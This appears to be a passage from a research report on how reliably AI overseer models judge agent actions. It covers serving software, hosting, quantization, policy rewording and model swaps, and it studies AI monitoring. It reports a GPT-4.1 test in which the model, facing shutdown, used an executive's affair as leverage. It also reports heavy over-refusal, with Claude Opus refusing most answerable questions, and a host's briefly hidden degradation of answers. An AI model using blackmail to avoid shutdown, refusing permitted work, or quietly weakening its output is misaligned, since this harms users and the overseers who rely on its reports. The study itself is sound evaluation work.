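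With greedy decoding and matched settings, how closely the scores agreed depended on both the model and the program running it. Compared with Hugging Face's basic software, Ollama shifted the scores of Llama 3.2 1B by an average of 5.5 points out of 100 and LangChain by 4.9, but vLLM by only 0.1. Qwen2.5 1.5B shifted most under vLLM, by 2.5 points. Gemma 3 1B never shifted by more than 1 point on average.

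LangChain provides the most informative comparison because it used the same weights and engine as the baseline. Masoudian and colleagues attribute Llama's shift with LangChain to the way it handled the prompt. The operator's words were unchanged, but the model received them formatted differently. Ollama also converts the weights to its own file format, so the study could not separate the effect of the conversion from that of the message template.

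On four of the six benchmarks, more than 5% of Llama's answers switched between correct and incorrect in 14 of 16 combinations of program and settings. On one bias benchmark the share reached 48%. Average scores concealed much of this change because many of the switches cancelled out. If an overseer starts blocking ten valid refunds and ten invalid ones that it used to allow, its accuracy stays the same, but twenty customers get a different result.

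Default settings added more variation. If the user specified no limit, vLLM stopped after 16 tokens and the Hugging Face programs after 20, while Ollama kept going. Default temperatures ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. An overseer that explains itself before answering would be cut off at 16 tokens, and the shop's code would find no verdict to read. About 39% of the variance under default settings was already present with greedy decoding and matched settings. Sampling and differing defaults added the other 61%, though the researchers caution that the causes interact and the split is approximate. An operator can remove most of that 61% by recording every setting and using the same values everywhere.

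The percentages can't be assumed to hold for the much larger models that most overseers run on, because Masoudian and colleagues did not test the effect of model size. They do cite work by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr that found differences between serving programs in larger models too. Their own study shows that a model's name and a temperature of zero are not enough to describe a test.

### Many hosts, one model name

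When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can host the model and sell access under the same name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) studied this market in the last quarter of 2025 using data from AI Ping, a service that directs requests to different hosts. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek V3/R1.

Hosts charged close to the developer's own prices, but they differed in speed, supported interfaces and maximum input length. The input limit could make an overseer unusable. If the agent's log exceeds that limit, the overseer cannot read all of it, however well it judges shorter logs.

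Hosts also reported failures inconsistently. Some returned an empty reply with the status code 200, which normally means success, and others put an error message inside a reply marked as successful. If the shop's code pays a refund whenever a successful reply doesn't contain the word BLOCK, it will treat either kind of failure as approval. The code should pay only on an explicit ALLOW.

A customer's requests may go to different hosts, because routing services such as AI Ping choose a host for each one. In the study, 77.1% of the default routing configurations put performance ahead of other goals, so Monday's lamp and Tuesday's lamp could go to different companies if a different host was faster on Tuesday. Individual hosts also changed. For several models, the delay before the first word was shorter in the last week of observation than in the first, which Li and colleagues read as a sign that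 hosts keep adjusting their systems after launch.

The study did not compare the hosts' answers, so it does not show how often verdicts would differ. Li and colleagues list changes a host might make without changing the model's name, such as compressing the model, fine-tuning it, rewriting prompts or redirecting requests to a related version, but they did not measure how often any of this happens. The paper discloses that several of them work for the company behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that hosts differ. For an auditor, "DeepSeek V3.2" therefore refers to a family of services, and a test on one host is weak evidence about another until somebody has run the same cases on both.

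### Compression and the checks that miss it

Compression, or quantization, stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested how this affects safety behaviour. The main experiment gave the same prompts to versions of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, ranging from 16 bits per weight to about 1.1. The labels on such versions are approximate because some parts of the model keep a higher precision. The "4-bit" version averaged 5.2 bits per weight, and the "2-bit" version averaged 2.8.

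In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) combined short tests, such as whether the model refuses a harmful request, with open-ended questions that a model could answer with a stereotype. One example comes from a landlord whose late-paying tenants include students and middle-aged people. Two other models then judged whether the answers endorsed a stereotype.

| Result, in % | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
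|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses directly harmful requests | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Avoids bias in multiple-choice questions | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Stereotypes in open-ended answers, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Stereotypes in the same answers, judged by Qwen3 8B | not run | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

Every version would have passed the short tests, yet Claude Sonnet 5 found stereotypes in about a quarter of the open-ended answers. This is good evidence that short safety checks can miss a problem, but weaker evidence that compression caused it, because Ferrara did not ask the uncompressed model these open-ended questions. The judges disagree on whether stereotypes increased with further compression, and Ferrara calls that part provisional. A separate set of open-ended prompts gives clearer evidence that compression has an effect. The independent judge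 rated 13.5% of answers as biased for the 5.2-bit version and 23.0% for the 2.8-bit version, and the other judge also found a rise.

Ferrara explains the pattern by the margins between competing words. Compression changes every weight slightly, which shifts these margins. The typical size of the shift, σ, doubles with each bit removed. If the margin is m, the chance that the model's choice flips is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A choice with a margin of 3σ flips about 0.1% of the time, rising to 6.7% after losing one bit and 23% after losing two. A choice that starts at 12σ flips only about 0.1% of the time even after losing two bits. On this account, training has given refusals wide margins but did not directly target stereotypes in open-ended answers. Ferrara presents this explanation as consistent with the data, not as proved.

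The results are partly reassuring for an overseer, because a one-word verdict resembles the short tests more than the open-ended ones. But here too, individual answers can change while the average stays steady. Ferrara cites a study by Rath and Maliakkal in which three-bit compression made 6 to 21% of previously unbiased multiple-choice answers stereotypical. The refund verdicts most likely to change would again be those with narrow margins, such as the one on the scuffed lamp. An operator can't rule this out by checking the model file, since the same file may run at different precision in different serving programs. Ferrara therefore argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested and should include that version's precision.

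### Changes that the host does not show

An operator who wants stability can pin the model, which means requesting a fixed snapshot by its exact identifier. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind an identifier stay the same for as long as it exists, but the software around them, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change, and these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Some older names on Anthropic's service point to the latest dated snapshot of a version, so they are not pinned.

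Anthropic went well beyond minor differences when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model's 319-page system card, a document on its testing and safeguards, included a paragraph that Willison (2026) preserved. It said the company would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, such as those about training infrastructure. Fable 5 visibly handed requests on topics such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, but the new limits would "not be visible to the user".

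According to the paragraph, Anthropic could modify the prompt, add numbers to the model's internal state to steer its output, or apply a small set of extra trained weights. The user would get a worse answer that looked ordinary. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up competitors who might lack adequate safeguards. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers and developers protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". By June 10 Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records the change on June 11. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers the safeguard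 now goes to a Claude Opus model, and the user sees a notice. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a stated reason, unless the developer has opted in to a fallback, in which case the response records the fallback.

The mention of prompt modification is the most troubling part for a prompt-only protocol. Even if an operator had pinned the model, archived the policy text and logged every request, the overseer might still have received a different prompt from the one in the log. The refund shop was unlikely to be affected, because lamp refunds have nothing to do with training language models. But a laboratory that used Fable 5 to oversee its own coding agents would have sent it the material the classifier was meant to detect, and the overseer could have become less effective on the work that most needed checking.

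The figure of 0.03% is a poor guide to how often such a laboratory would trigger the limits, because Anthropic expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations accounted for all of the affected requests and sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have triggered the limits. If they sent more traffic than average, the share would have been lower, but still far above 0.03%.

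Routine testing would probably have missed it. Suppose the laboratory reran a hundred standard test cases every morning. Unless some of them concerned frontier model development, the classifier would not have intervened and the results would have looked normal. A measured error rate can stop being valid this way without anyone noticing, which is a harder problem for the instrument view than random noise. An operator can detect noise by repeating a request often enough, but a hidden intervention may appear only on a topic that the tests don't cover.

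Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* concludes that published training goals cannot guarantee behaviour if a host can intervene while the model is running. It notes that under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about any way it is failing to help, whereas the safeguard plausibly pushed the system in the opposite direction. A host could apply such interventions to one topic or even one person, and withdraw them quickly. Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions and publish "system specs" covering the whole deployed system as well as the model. It gives no example of a host secretly intervening in this way, and in the Fable case the company disclosed the policy, though obscurely. But a customer who sees only the answers cannot reliably confirm that a host is keeping such a pledge.

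Visible fallbacks are much easier to handle, but they also change what a test measures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker model was answering them. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score published there under Fable 5's name would describe another model. If even one of an overseer's requests falls back to Opus, that verdict comes from a model whose error rate the operator may never have measured. The operator should store the fallback notice with the verdict, and send the case to a person if the overseer returns a refusal.

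## Whether rewording the policy changes the verdict

An operator can keep the snapshot, the host and every setting the same and still change the overseer's input by editing the policy. Many edits are meant only to make the policy clearer. For example, a lawyer might replace "must not" with "is prohibited", or a manager might move an exception to the top of the page so that staff notice it. Such an edit is an equivalent rewrite if people agree that it leaves every rule unchanged. If equivalent rewrites change overseers' verdicts, operators need to test even these edits.

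### When two wordings mean the same

The worry about wording began with much older models. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could change a model's accuracy on some tests by as much as 76 points. More recently, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of word choice and sentence structure separately by rewording a general-knowledge test given to 23 models. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.64.

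In one of their examples, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow has the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities". A well-read person might still guess it, but the rewrite has removed the term that the question was testing. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from changes to the questions rather than from models misreading them.

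Weng and colleagues checked equivalence more strictly in their study of safety policies. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six dimensions, and a rewrite passed only if all three found all six preserved. They accepted 97% of the supposedly equivalent rewrites on first reading. A model then rewrote the others until they passed too. Applied to the refund shop's rule on final-sale items, the six dimensions would catch edits like these:

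| Dimension | An edit to rule 2 that would fail |
|---|---|
| Force | "Block" becomes "consider blocking" |
| Scope | "a final-sale item" becomes "a discounted item" |
| Exceptions | "arrived damaged" becomes "arrived damaged or late" |
| Burden of proof | "unless the log records damage" becomes "if the log shows that the item arrived intact" |
| Default | The shop adds "if in doubt, allow the refund" |
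| Threshold | "damaged" becomes "badly damaged" |

With this check in place, synonyms had the smallest effect of the three kinds of equivalent rewrite on every overseer that Weng and colleagues tested, whereas Kostić and colleagues found the reverse. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that a good part of the effect of synonyms comes from carelessly chosen words.

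### Subtracting repeat noise

An overseer that disagrees with itself will seem to react to any rewrite, because some of its verdicts would have changed anyway. The excess flip rate corrects for this:

*excess flip rate = share of verdicts that differ between the old and new wording − share that differ between two runs of the old wording*

Correcting for verdicts that change even when the wording doesn't can reverse a comparison between models. Under equivalent rewrites, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 4.3%. But GPT-5.4-mini also gave different verdicts on 6.8% of pairs of identical requests, compared with 0.7% for Haiku. Subtracting these rates leaves an excess flip rate of 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6% for Haiku, so Haiku is more sensitive to wording.

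The excess can also be negative. Suppose the overseer allows a refund on a scuffed lamp with probability p under the old wording and q under the new one. Two runs with different wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and two runs with the old wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The excess is the difference, (q − p)(1 − 2p). If the edit makes the overseer less consistent, lowering the probability of a refund from 0.9 to 0.7, the excess is 16 points. The reverse change, from 0.7 to 0.9, gives an excess of −8 points, although the probability moves by the same amount. An excess near zero is therefore convincing evidence that the wording matters little only when repeat noise is low.

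### Five overseers and one safety policy

Weng and colleagues gave each overseer records of what AI agents had done and a policy listing six kinds of unsafe conduct, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing a user's data without authorisation. The overseer had to answer SAFE or UNSAFE. Four of the overseers were small, cheap models of the kind that companies use for routine checks, and the fifth was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Each ran at a temperature of zero and was given the original policy three times to measure how much its answers varied when the wording stayed the same.

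Each overseer then saw five rewrites. Three were equivalent: one rearranged the sentences, one used synonyms, and one moved the exceptions to the front. The other two made slight but real changes. One softened "must not" to "should avoid", and the other described safe conduct before unsafe conduct. A separate experiment replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The strict policy told the overseer to answer UNSAFE when in doubt, and the lenient one told it to lean toward SAFE.

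| Overseer (all figures in %) | Repeat noise | Excess: sentences rearranged | Excess: synonyms | Excess: exception moved | Excess: all three pooled | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
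| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

The pooled effect was statistically significant for Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini but not for GPT-5.4-mini. However, the GPT-5.4-mini average combines an excess of 3.2% on one set of agent records with an excess of −2.9% on another.

Gemini's figures omit answers that the software could not read. If every unreadable answer to a rewrite counted as a changed verdict, Gemini's pooled excess would be 26.6% instead of 7.6%. For an operator using Gemini as the overseer, how the code handles unreadable answers could matter more than how the policy is worded.

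### Moving an exception

Moving exceptions to the front had the largest effect on Haiku and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's excess of 9.1% has a wide margin of error, from 3.2% to 14.6%, but the effect reappeared when Weng and colleagues later collected the data again (9.5%) and when they tested a different policy (7.2%).

The shop could make the same edit to rule 2, which now ends with its exception for damaged items. A manager who wanted staff to see the exception first might write:

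> Exception for damaged items: rule 2 does not apply if the log records that the item arrived damaged.
>
> 2\. Block a refund on a final-sale item.

A person applying all the rules would reach the same verdict on every refund as before the edit, but an overseer with DeepSeek's weakness might not. The average also understates the risk for final-sale items, the only refunds that depend on the exception. If one refund in ten involves a final-sale item and the edit changes verdicts only on those, an excess of 2% across all refunds means an excess of 20% on final-sale items.

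The manager could also easily have gotten this edit wrong by writing, "Allow a refund if the log records that the item arrived damaged." This sounds like the old exception, but it grants permission for the refund, whereas the old exception only lifted rule 2. Rule 1 still blocked a refund for a damaged lamp if the customer complained after 40 days, and rule 3 still escalated a refund request for a damaged $900 television. Under the new sentence, both refunds might go through.

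Some of the changed verdicts in Weng and colleagues' experiment may be reasonable responses to a permission that the rewording added. In the example they publish, the original clause forbids sharing private information without verified authorisation. The reworded version puts the exception first and adds that, once an agent has verified authorisation, "sharing of private information is acceptable". The annotators accepted such rewrites as equivalent, but a ban with an exception doesn't quite state that the excepted act is acceptable.

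That explanation doesn't fit every case. In one record, an agent republished copyrighted public-health material. Human labellers had marked this safe, and so had DeepSeek in all three runs with the original policy. When the policy began with the exception, DeepSeek labelled the record UNSAFE on the grounds that the agent had not verified its authorisation for commercial use. Here the rewrite made the overseer stricter, which an added permission cannot explain. Weng and colleagues suggest that the overseer gave more weight to authorisation because the policy now mentioned it first.

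Liu and Chu (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They treat a model as a mathematical function and estimate an upper limit on how much the log probability of the next token can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. The limit depends on how steeply the output changes with the input and on how far apart the model represents the two prompts. Smaller neural networks tend to cluster similar inputs, but large language models spread them out, which keeps the limit high. A large change is therefore possible but not certain, and even a large change would not alter a verdict with a wide enough margin.

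### Small edits and real changes

Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their general conclusion that overseers respond to equivalent rewrites and real policy changes "with comparable strength" and cannot tell the two apart. Relaxing the policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, while the pooled excess from equivalent rewrites ranged from −0.8% to 7.6%. After subtracting repeat noise from both, the real change had about 4 times the effect of the rewrites on Gemini, 9 times on Haiku, 19 times on DeepSeek and 50 times on GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no excess from the rewrites.

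The evidence supports the claim better for subtle changes. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" produced an excess of 4.9% with Haiku and 6.1% with Gemini, close to what the equivalent rewrites produced. If the shop softened one verb and rearranged another sentence, it could not tell from the number of changed verdicts which edit had altered a rule. But the annotators judged that 30% of the subtle changes had not altered the policy on any of the six dimensions, which weakens this comparison.

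The large response to the lenient policy also needs scrutiny, because the direction of the changes alone doesn't show that the overseers changed the right verdicts. Nearly every changed verdict went from UNSAFE to SAFE, as it should, and Weng and colleagues take this as confirmation that the overseers read the policy. One set of records had two human labels for each case, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. The study calls a case clear when the two labels agree and ambiguous when they differ. The four small overseers changed their verdict on 34% to 78% of the ambiguous cases, but also on 30% to 68% of the clear ones.

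The human labellers used their own strict and lenient standards, which may have differed less than the two policies did. Even so, the overseers seem to have shifted toward SAFE almost uniformly, largely regardless of which cases the policy change should have affected. If a shop relaxed its policy on damaged goods, for example, the overseer might allow more refunds on damaged items, as intended, but also on items that arrived intact.

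Changed verdicts on clear cases are the best evidence that equivalent rewrites cause real trouble. The excess flip rate on these cases was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini's readable answers. For the first three, that is about one clear case in thirty. These rates are lower than the study's headline figure, that 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were "unreasonable", but they are more useful to an operator because they exclude changes that would occur if the same prompt were rerun, and because they are percentages of clear cases rather than of changed verdicts.

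Rewording the policy can improve a verdict. In one of the study's examples, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, and the overseer called this UNSAFE in every run with the original policy. Moving the exception changed the verdict to SAFE, which was the better answer. Weng and colleagues list the case as a measurement failure, and it does show instability.

### The Policy Invariance Score

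Weng and colleagues combine their results into a single number, the Policy Invariance Score, which they want published with other details of the overseer on a form called a Judge Card. It uses three quantities:

- E, the pooled excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as zero
- D, the share of strict-to-lenient changes that go in the expected direction
- U, the share of all flips under the five rewrites that they call unreasonable, because an equivalent rewrite changed the verdict on a clear case

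The score is 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U], with a minimum of zero. For GPT-5.4-mini, E is 0.011, D is 0.992 and U is 0.18. The deduction is 5 × (0.0044 + 0.0024 + 0.054), or about 0.30, which gives the published score of 0.70, rated "Moderate". For GPT-5.6 Sol, E counts as 0, D is 1 and U is 0.31, so the score is 1 − 5 × 0.093, or about 0.54, rated "Fragile".

The stronger model therefore scores worse, although it showed no excess flips and its response to the lenient policy was perfectly directed. Its entire deduction comes from U, which is not corrected for repeat noise. GPT-5.6 Sol gave different verdicts on 6.3% of identical pairs, and some of those differences happened to fall on clear cases during an equivalent rewrite.

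If wording had no effect and noise affected every case equally often, U, the share of flips counted as "unreasonable", would depend only on how many rewrites were equivalent and how many labelled cases were clear. Three of the five rewrites were equivalent. In the records used for GPT-5.6 Sol, two-thirds of the labelled cases were clear, so noise alone would give a U of 3/5 × 2/3 = 40%, compared with the observed 31%. For GPT-5.4-mini, only half were clear, so noise alone would give 30%, compared with the observed 18%. Part of the gap between the two models' scores therefore comes from the mix of cases. Without U, GPT-5.6 Sol would score 1.00 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.97.

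U is also the wrong measure for an operator, because it is the share of flips that are unreasonable and ignores how many flips there are. If one overseer flips 2 verdicts in 1,000, 1 of them unreasonably, and another flips 200, 20 of them unreasonably, U is 50% for the first and 10% for the second. This term therefore penalises the first overseer five times as heavily, even though the second made twenty times as many unreasonable flips.

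The wide spread of scores also comes partly from the scaling. The lowest score, 0.03, is Gemini's when all its unreadable answers are counted as flips. Weng and colleagues chose the multiplier of 5 so that this worst result would be near zero. With a multiplier of 1, the same deductions would give Gemini 0.80 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.94. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are a judgment about which failures matter most, and they publish the three components separately. An operator would do better to read the components, starting with the excess flip rate on clear cases.

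### How far one measurement carries

Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy, built from a different list of risks. Of the four small overseers, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess under the first policy but the highest under the second, at 6.1%. Haiku's excess fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. An overseer may therefore handle rewordings of one policy well and those of another badly.

The results also changed over time. When the researchers collected new data with the first policy, Gemini's excess fell from 7.6% to 3.2%, and DeepSeek's Policy Invariance Score rose from 0.28 to 0.48. They suspect that the providers had updated the models in between. Chance may also explain some of the change, since each overseer judged only a few hundred cases.

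The instrument view fits these results best of the three views of how far to trust a protocol. Equivalent rewrites had no excess effect on GPT-5.6 Sol but did affect the cheaper models that operators often choose, mostly by modest amounts. Each measurement covers one policy at one date, so the shop can't take its overseer's sensitivity from a published table and apply it to refunds.

An operator that rewords the policy would have to run its own test. According to the study's formula, with repeat noise of 5%, the operator needs about 185 cases for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 5 points over that noise, and 477 cases to detect 3 points. It could reduce the number by choosing cases that depend on the rule it has edited.

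Edits that leave the rules unchanged are also worth testing. Weng and colleagues added a version number, a review date and similar notes to the policy, which changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts before any correction for noise. Of the 43 changes across the four small overseers, 35 went from SAFE to UNSAFE, possibly because the official-looking notes made the policy sound stricter.

### A wider test of judges

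Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested many more models but reworded simpler instructions. Their current benchmark, which replaces a first version they withdrew, has 880 items in four tasks and covers 25 judges from eight vendors. A typical pair of instructions is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each with a request to answer YES or NO.

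Each judge saw every item four times, twice with each wording. The benchmark subtracts the judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across the two wordings. Repeating both wordings avoids the problem of negative excess. In the lamp example, if the probability of ALLOW is p with one wording and q with the other, the expected loss of agreement becomes (p − q)². This is 4 percentage points whether the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.7 or from 0.7 to 0.9.

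| Task | What the judge does | Average loss of agreement, in points | Clearly more than 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rates a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 | Yes |
| Factuality | Says whether a statement is correct | 5.7 | Yes |
| Preference | Picks the better of two answers | 4.5 | Not established |
| Relevance | Picks the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 | Not established |

The last column uses the smallest loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider important in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. All four tasks would clear it if the 25 judges were independent, but seven come from a single vendor. Models from one vendor share training data and methods, so treating them as independent would count a shared weakness several times. Only coherence and factuality clear the threshold when the judges are grouped by vendor.

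Most of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Rewording the policy will therefore probably affect an overseer that gives a risk score more than one that answers ALLOW, BLOCK or ESCALATE.

The yes-or-no factuality task is the closest to a refund verdict, and its loss of 5.7 points falls within the range that Weng and colleagues found. This agreement is encouraging, but the benchmark includes no OpenAI model, and no independent person checked whether its 40 pairs of instructions are equivalent. It also rewords a single question, whereas a refund policy has several rules that interact.

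Choosing a larger model does not reliably reduce the effect of rewording. Among three sizes of Qwen 3, the loss on relevance was 3.2 points for the smallest, 0.4 for the middle one and 3.6 for the largest. Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models were not consistently more robust.

The benchmark also shows that noise can make a judge look less sensitive to wording than it is. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the coherence task both directly and inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. In the harness, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured loss from rewording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points. They therefore disregard results from any judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on a task. An operator should test the overseer inside the software that will run it, and check the repeat noise before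 trusting a small measured loss from rewording.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that models appear sensitive to wording because researchers score their answers badly. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve wordings of the instructions. A common way to score multiple-choice tests ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the listed options. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model read the answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

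The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across wordings, with the average correlation between pairs of wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions did about as well as the judge. The objection therefore applies to crude scoring, whether by software or by a model.

The objection is a good reason to distrust older figures, including those from 2023, but it applies less to the studies of overseers. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that Hua and colleagues compared ways to score a model, whereas the question here is how stable the scorer is. An overseer also has to choose from a few fixed verdicts, so the software will rarely miss a correct answer because of unusual wording.

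The human ratings in *Flaw or Artifact?* also vary more across wordings than its averages suggest. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve wordings. The answers were all correct or all incorrect on 73% of the questions, while at least one wording changed the result on the other 27%. As in the comparison of serving programs, changes in opposite directions cancelled out, so average accuracy barely changed. With twelve wordings, though, an independent 2.6% chance of a different result under each would be enough to produce that 27%.

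Scoring errors can still make it look as if rewording the policy changed the verdict. Suppose a new version refers to "approving" refunds, and the overseer starts to answer APPROVE instead of ALLOW. Code that searches for ALLOW will find no verdict, and the test will wrongly count this as a changed decision. The shop's staff should read a sample of the raw replies before they attribute the change to the model.

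### Rewording the working model's prompt

The same question arises when the rules are in the working model's own prompt, because a safety test done with one wording may not predict behaviour under another. A small 2026 project examined this in 14 models, using tests for three undesirable behaviours: dishonesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers made 26 variations of each user prompt, ranging from typing errors to changes of tone, and repeated the originals 20 times to measure noise.

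The results were mostly inconsistent. Deeper changes did not reliably have larger effects than typing errors, nor were more capable models reliably more consistent. On the sycophancy test, nearly all the models changed more when the prompt was varied than when it was repeated unchanged, and presenting the request as hypothetical consistently made them more sycophantic. With only two or three base prompts per test and four repeats of each variation, the project could detect large effects but not rule out moderate ones. Presenting a real request as hypothetical also changes what the user is asking, so it would probably fail the six-dimension check for equivalence.

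A more controlled experiment in 2026 used Prism, a tool in which AI agents design and run tests of safety evaluations. The experiment tested GPT-4.1, now an old model, and changed the system prompt in a well-known scenario where a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Removing a sentence that praised independent work, or replacing it with a neutral one of similar length, made no clear difference to how often the model used the affair as leverage.

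Removing that sentence together with two other instructions changed how the model used the affair. It used the affair in 90% of runs, down from 96%, a difference that chance could explain. But it pressured the executive directly in 26% of runs, down from 74%. Instead, it usually told a sympathetic colleague about the affair and urged that person to apply the pressure.

The scenario's standard scoring did not detect this. It counts blackmail only if the model emails the executive and its response contains the word "blackmail" or "leverage", so the published score fell from 78% to 26%. Anyone relying on that score would have concluded that deleting a few instructions had prevented most of the blackmail.

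These deletions changed the substance of the instructions, so the result isn't evidence about equivalent rewrites. It does affect how an operator should test any edit. Suppose the shop rewords its agent's prompt and the overseer then blocks half as many refunds. The agent may be proposing fewer improper refunds, or it may have started giving customers store credit, which none of the four rules covers and the overseer never sees.

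## Moving the protocol to a newer or different model

An operator can also change the model while keeping the policy's wording the same. The shop may want a cheaper or more capable overseer, or the host may retire the old model. Copying the four refund rules into the new model's system prompt takes a minute, but it doesn't carry over the old model's own tendencies, which also shaped its verdicts.

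### Ten models with one generic prompt

Those tendencies differ widely between models. In *The Harness Is the Contract*, Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues (2026) put 146 questions to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The questions were like those that public bodies in South Australia receive, on subjects such as court procedure, housing and bushfire preparation. Sixteen of them (11%) should have been refused. With the default prompt, GPT-5.4-mini refused 1.4% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.3%.

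The study also publishes each model's F1 score, from which we can calculate how many refusals were right. If a model refuses r questions, c of them rightly, then F1 = 2c/(r + 16), where 16 is the number of questions it should have refused. Opus refused 142 questions and scored 0.2025, so c = 16. It refused all 16 questions it should have refused, but also 126 of the 130 it should have answered. GPT-5.4-mini refused only two questions, neither of them among the 16.

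The default prompt was a generic message asking for a good assistant's answer, with sections on uncertainty and safety, and it gave no rule about which questions to refuse. The spread therefore shows what models do when the text leaves the decision to them, rather than a policy failing to transfer. That still matters to the shop, since every policy leaves something open. A cautious new overseer might block every scuffed lamp that the old one allowed.

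The spread also appears outside South Australia. In May 2026, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic gave 19 models identical prompts about biological research in *RefusalBench*, and strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. They also included 15 prompts that any model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse them.

### What more specific instructions changed

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues then put each model inside a harness of about 3,000 lines of code. One part adds written requirements to the system prompt, five for every question and about fifteen more depending on the topic. Another restricts the model to 951 listed government sources. The last makes the model fill in eight fields for a program to read, including whether it refuses and whether it escalates to a person. The model still decides whether to refuse, so for that decision the harness works mainly as a longer prompt with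 required output fields.

Refusal rates now ranged from 6.8% to 28.8%, a spread of 21.9 points instead of 95.9. The counts for four of the models, again calculated from the published rates and scores, show why the spread narrowed.

| Model | Default: right refusals (of 16) | Default: wrong refusals (of 130) | Harness: right refusals (of 16) | Harness: wrong refusals (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
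| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 126 | 16 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 74 | 13 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the architecture around a model, and that an institution that owns the harness can swap the model inside it. The fall in wrong refusals supports their conclusion, with Opus going from refusing 93% of the 56 low-risk questions to refusing none.

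The rise in correct refusals is much weaker evidence, because the harness used the benchmark's own labels to decide what text to add to the prompts for 43 questions. These included all 16 questions where refusal was the correct response, and for those the harness added a line telling the model to refuse unsafe requests and to mark the refusal field. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues disclose this and regard the added lines as formatting instructions, but an operator would not have these labels in actual use.

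On the other 103 questions, refusal rates still converged, but agreement about which questions to refuse did not improve. Of the questions that at least one of two models refused, both refused 12.7% on average with the default prompt and 10.5% with the harness. An operator who compared only the old and new overseers' block rates could therefore see matching rates and miss that the overseers were blocking different cases.

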